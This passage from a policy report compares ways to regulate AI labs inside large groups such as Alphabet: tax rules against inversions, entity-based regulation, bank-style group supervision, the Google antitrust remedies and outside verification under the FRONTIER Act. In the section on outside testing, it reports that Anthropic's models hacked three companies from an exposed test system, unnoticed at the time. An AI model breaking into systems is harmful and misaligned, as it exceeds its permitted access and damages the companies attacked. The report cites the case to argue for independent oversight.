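The Sanders bill would give companies a much stronger reason to leave, and it includes a rule against one way of doing so, the corporate inversion. In an inversion, an American company combines with a foreign one, usually smaller, under a foreign parent. Current tax law treats that parent as American if the old company's shareholders own at least 80% of it, and removes some tax benefits if they own at least 60%. In 2015 the drug company Pfizer planned a $160 billion merger with Allergan, based in Ireland, that would have left Pfizer's shareholders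 with about 56%. The Treasury responded with a rule that disregarded some of Allergan's recently issued shares, which raised that percentage, and Pfizer abandoned the deal in April 2016.

For AI companies, the bill would lower the shareholder threshold to anything above 50%, which would have covered Pfizer's plan as it stood. The bill would also treat the foreign parent as American, whatever the shareholders' percentage, if executives ran the group mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets or income was there.

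The rule has an exception for a group with "substantial business activities" in its new home country. Under the tax regulations the bill cites, that means at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets and income must be there. A lab could meet the asset test fairly easily by building data centers in Canada, but moving a quarter of its researchers and profits there would be a real relocation. The Treasury could raise the required share.

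A company could also avoid an inversion. The inversion rule applies when a foreign company acquires substantially all of an American AI company's property. A group that left its old lab in California and started the next one in Singapore, with new staff and rented computers, might never make such an acquisition. The bill's definition of an AI company is not limited to American corporations, so the tax might still legally cover the Singapore lab. But the Treasury would struggle to make a foreign company with no American assets issue half its shares to the United States, and the bill does not authorize barring such a company from the American market.

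## Could other rules achieve the same with less disruption?

Breaking up Alphabet would be slow and expensive, and companies could avoid part of the law by reorganizing. Lawmakers also have milder options that would leave DeepMind inside Google. They can regulate the developer as a whole, supervise the entire group, restrict how the group behaves, or require outside testing.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

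Most frontier AI laws apply once a model crosses a computing threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes basing coverage on the company instead. Its sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Revenue is not part of the test, so a lab that spends $10 billion a year and sells almost nothing would still be covered after a spin-off.

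Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that training compute is a good guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before it answers. It beat many larger frontier models at coding, but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Regulators would also have to decide how to count failed training runs, or the computing power one model uses to write training examples for another, and labs could exploit the answers to stay just under the threshold. A law that applied only once a model showed a dangerous ability would have the worse flaw of discouraging labs from looking for such abilities.

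Many hazards also have little to do with any single model. A lab could lose a valuable training method to a spy, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to catch such problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a lapse in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug law, by contrast, can concentrate on the product, because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does later.

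The paper does not specify what a covered company would have to do, and the options range from publishing safety information to inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants. One option is a regular report on any dangerous abilities the company has found in models it is training, storing or using, which would avoid the question of whether an updated Gemini counts as a new model. Another is a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Such rules could have covered Google's transfer of its 90-person risk team to the lobbying division, which would not affect whether the company met a computing threshold.

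Regulating the whole developer would therefore let a supervisor see much of what separation is meant to reveal, but it would not change who profits from an early launch or give rival labs a place on Google's search page.

A company could try to escape the trigger by dividing its research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with this, for example by holding owners responsible for a sham company or by treating companies under common control as one. They add that the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so an attempt would be obvious. A common-control rule is safer because the New York taxi case showed how reluctant courts can be to hold an owner responsible for a business divided into small companies.

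Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about dangerous models becoming cheap to build. If small developers could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold would miss them. The two admit they have no very good answer, though they favour spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. Separation would also miss small developers, because they have no large parent company to be separated from.

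### Supervising the whole group

A rule for "the developer" still has to specify whether that means DeepMind or all of Alphabet. Financial regulators faced the same question when technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent moved into payments and lending. *Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares two answers, labelled segregation and inclusion.

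Segregation means putting all of a group's financial businesses under one holding company. In the strictest version, those businesses could not use the group's technology, and the law would severely limit the data they exchanged with its shops or social networks. In China's version, groups above a certain size that control two or more kinds of financial company must put them under a holding company, which can have no more than 15% of its assets in other business.

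Inclusion leaves the links between a company's financial and commercial businesses in place and makes the parent company responsible for them. The parent would have to map how the businesses depend on each other, assess how serious each failure would be, and test its plans for dealing with failures. It would record what data passes between the businesses and why, limit shared directors, and face extra scrutiny for any internal deal not made on arm's-length terms. The supervisor could also directly question the unit that provides a shared service.

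Under similar rules for AI, Google would have to find out in advance which of its products would stop working if a regulator suspended Gemini, and prepare substitutes. That would make a halt less disruptive, which is one of the benefits of separation. The parent would also have to document what DeepMind learns from Google's users, but it could keep sharing the data.

Ehrentraud and colleagues consider segregation simpler and probably easier to supervise. But they warn that barriers inside a group may fail in a crisis, and that strict barriers would remove the shared data and systems that make technology companies good at finance. Inclusion keeps those advantages, but supervisors would have to understand the whole group, and the burden could be excessive for a company with a small financial arm. Their inclusion regime is only a proposal, so it has no track record. Supervising Alphabet this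 way would probably be harder than supervising a group with a payment service, because Gemini is part of many Alphabet products.

American banking law also requires a company that controls a bank to be a "source of strength" for it, meaning that the company must be able to provide money if the bank gets into trouble. The Federal Reserve put this principle into its rules in 1984 but struggled to enforce it. When it tried to make MCorp, a Texas banking group, support its failing banks, a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the Federal Reserve lacked the power. The Supreme Court reversed that decision the next year because the lower courts had no jurisdiction, without deciding whether the Federal Reserve had the power. Congress put the duty into law in 2010.

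A more precise rule dates from 1991. If a bank's capital falls too low, regulators can accept its recovery plan only if its parent company guarantees the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets.

A duty like this could help when an AI subsidiary cannot pay for the harm it causes, but lawmakers would have to change it. They would need to raise the 5% limit substantially, since the parent of a lab with $10 billion in assets would owe at most $500 million after an accident that did $50 billion of damage. They would also need to give victims their own claim against the parent, because bank parents owe their support to the bank.

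Like any parent guarantee, the duty would also weaken containment, because a large enough accident at the lab could endanger Alphabet's other businesses.

### Why two judges kept Google whole

American judges have twice found that Google held an illegal monopoly, and both times they chose conduct rules over a break-up. The FCC made a similar choice in 1986, when it stopped requiring telephone companies to use separate subsidiaries.

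Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, mainly by paying companies such as Apple and Samsung to make Google the default search engine. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and possibly, later, the Android phone system. Mehta refused in September 2025, reasoning that Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restrictions. He wrote in the ruling's summary that the plaintiffs had "overreached" (reproduced in *Antitrust*, a collection of course materials; Picker, 2025).

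Mehta restricted Google's contracts instead. Google may still pay other companies to carry Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. But it may not make payment for one of these products depend on a partner carrying another or keeping any of them for more than a year. It also may not stop partners from offering rival search engines, browsers or AI products, and it must share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

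Generative AI gave Judge Mehta a reason to be cautious about a break-up, because he thought well-funded AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been in decades. But Google could also dominate chatbots with the kind of contract it had used in search, so the order covers Gemini. The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains in a separate section why the remedies include AI products.

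Judge Leonie Brinkema made a similar choice in September 2026, in a case about the software that sells advertising space on websites. Google had illegally tied together AdX, its exchange for auctioning the space, and DFP, its tool that publishers use to offer it. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell both, but Brinkema called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

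*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains why Judge Brinkema did not order a sale. She thought a sale would be too complex and that rules on data sharing and compatibility would achieve the same result. She also accepted Google's argument that courts do not order sales in cases of illegal tying, and criticized the government for having no committed buyer. Interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. AI was again a factor, because Brinkema thought it might "threaten the stability and growth" of this kind of advertising.

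Conduct rules could also take effect sooner. Brinkema said in court that they could start during an appeal, while a sale probably could not, according to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire*.

The ruling requires DFP to work with rival exchanges in the same way as it does with AdX. Google's most popular tool for buying advertisements may not steer bids to AdX or DFP unless an advertiser's instructions call for it. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, rather than the fifteen the government had asked for.

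Montoya calls the rules a good first step but objects that Brinkema rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation and exempted DV360, the buying tool for large advertisers. The Current reported that a Justice Department lawyer had warned that Google would "test boundaries every step of the way". Google told the court that the government's own lead economist had accepted that well-designed and enforced conduct rules would make a sale unnecessary. Both arguments depend on enforcement, which has barely begun. Reason's *Judge rejects Trump administration's plan to break up Google's ad business* (2026) defended the outcome, arguing that punishing a company for building the best product doesn't help the businesses and users that antitrust law is supposed to protect.

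Two critics interviewed in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026) disagreed about who was to blame for Google avoiding a breakup. Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, accused the judges of "cowardice". Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, blamed the enforcers for not bringing in enough engineers to show that Google's systems could be separated. He asked why separating the advertising software would take so long if Gemini is as good at rewriting code as Google claims.

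Montoya also thinks events have contradicted Mehta's view of AI, because AI has strengthened Google's position in search. The Gemini app's billion users fit Montoya's view, though OpenAI and Anthropic have become the kind of well-funded rivals that Mehta expected.

The two rulings do not prevent Congress from separating an AI lab from its parent company, since a legislature does not have to prove that a company broke the law. A spin-off to existing shareholders would also need no buyer. But anyone asking a court to divide Google's AI would need much better engineering evidence than the government had in these cases.

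Conduct rules can provide one benefit of separation, fair access, in Google's dealings with other companies. A phone maker can now offer ChatGPT alongside Gemini without losing Google's payments. But the search order does not stop Google from putting Gemini's answers at the top of its own results, and neither order addresses whether a model is safe to release.

### Outside testing whatever the corporate form

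After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had hacked three companies months earlier, from a test system that a contractor had put online by mistake. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that nobody detected those break-ins at the time, and that the public knows about them only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Neither developer has a parent company, so a separation law would have made no difference.

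Freedman and Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, want Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, which Freedman's organisation supports. The bill would require the largest developers, whether independent or part of a larger group, to hire a licensed outside verifier. Under the House version, the verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would also examine risks from models that a company uses only internally. California's reports on new models can miss those risks for months.

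The verifier would have to report its findings at least every six months, to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so that managers could not soften them first. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to fix. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether those fixes were enough, and the developer would have to include the verifier's opinion in its own report to the department.

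The verifier would judge whether a company reduces catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This test leaves a lot of room for disagreement, but Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees its flexibility as an advantage over writing detailed technical standards into law.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The verifier could not block a release, but the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

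An emergency order could apply to particular users or purposes. For example, the Secretary could stop the public from using Gemini to search for software weaknesses while letting hospitals keep using it to sort scans. This weakens the argument that a lab must be separate before a regulator can safely halt it. The order would also cover modified versions of the model by default. It would bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly acted with them, so a company could not avoid it by moving the model to another subsidiary.

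The bill's ordinary penalties are small for a company of Google's size. The maximum is $1 million a day for each violation, while Alphabet takes in about $1.4 billion a day. A court could also order the company to comply. Verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing their licence. The bill offers no compensation to victims and does nothing to give rival labs fair access.

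Each developer would also choose its own verifier, subject to conflict-of-interest rules that the Commerce Department would write. A study of pollution audits suggests that those rules would matter a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely than auditors chosen and paid by the factories to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution. AI tests are harder to recheck than pollution readings, but verifiers would have the same incentive to please a paying client.

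Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the bill begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Anthropic found the old break-ins by going back through its own records, which supports Germer's case for keeping them.

OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. BillTrack50 lists six sponsors from both parties, but the bill is still in committee and will lapse with the current Congress in January. It would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, so weak federal enforcement could leave some states with less protection than their own laws would provide.

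### Which tool for which aim?

Independent release decisions are the hardest aim to achieve with these tools. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would still decide when to release a model unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could go further and require developers to get the verifier's approval before releasing their most capable models. Drug companies need approval before they sell a new medicine, but that process can take years, and an AI model may be out of date within months. The verifier would need a short deadline, and somebody would have to decide what happened if the verifier missed it.

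The table lists the least disruptive measure that plausibly serves each aim. The evidence in the last column comes from other industries, so applying it to AI requires judgment.

| Aim | Mildest plausible tool | What it leaves undone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair access | Conduct rules that require equal terms, with an outside monitor | The parent still decides what to build and can favour its own lab in ways that are hard to detect | Evidence: rivals' growth on BT's network after 2005 |
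| Data protection | Consent rules, plus a group-wide record of the data that reaches the lab | Models keep what they have already learned | **Judgment** |
| Independent release decisions | Approval by an outside verifier before release | The parent can still press the lab to hurry its work before the review | **Judgment** |
| Inspection | Outside testing required by law, with verifiers that the developer does not choose | Inspectors can miss dangers that nobody knows how to test for | Evidence: pollution audits in Gujarat |
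| Payment for harm | A parent guarantee that needs a regulator's consent to change, backed by insurance or money set aside | Damage greater than the parent and its insurers can pay for | Evidence for money set aside: Texas oil and gas bonds. **Judgment** for the guarantee |
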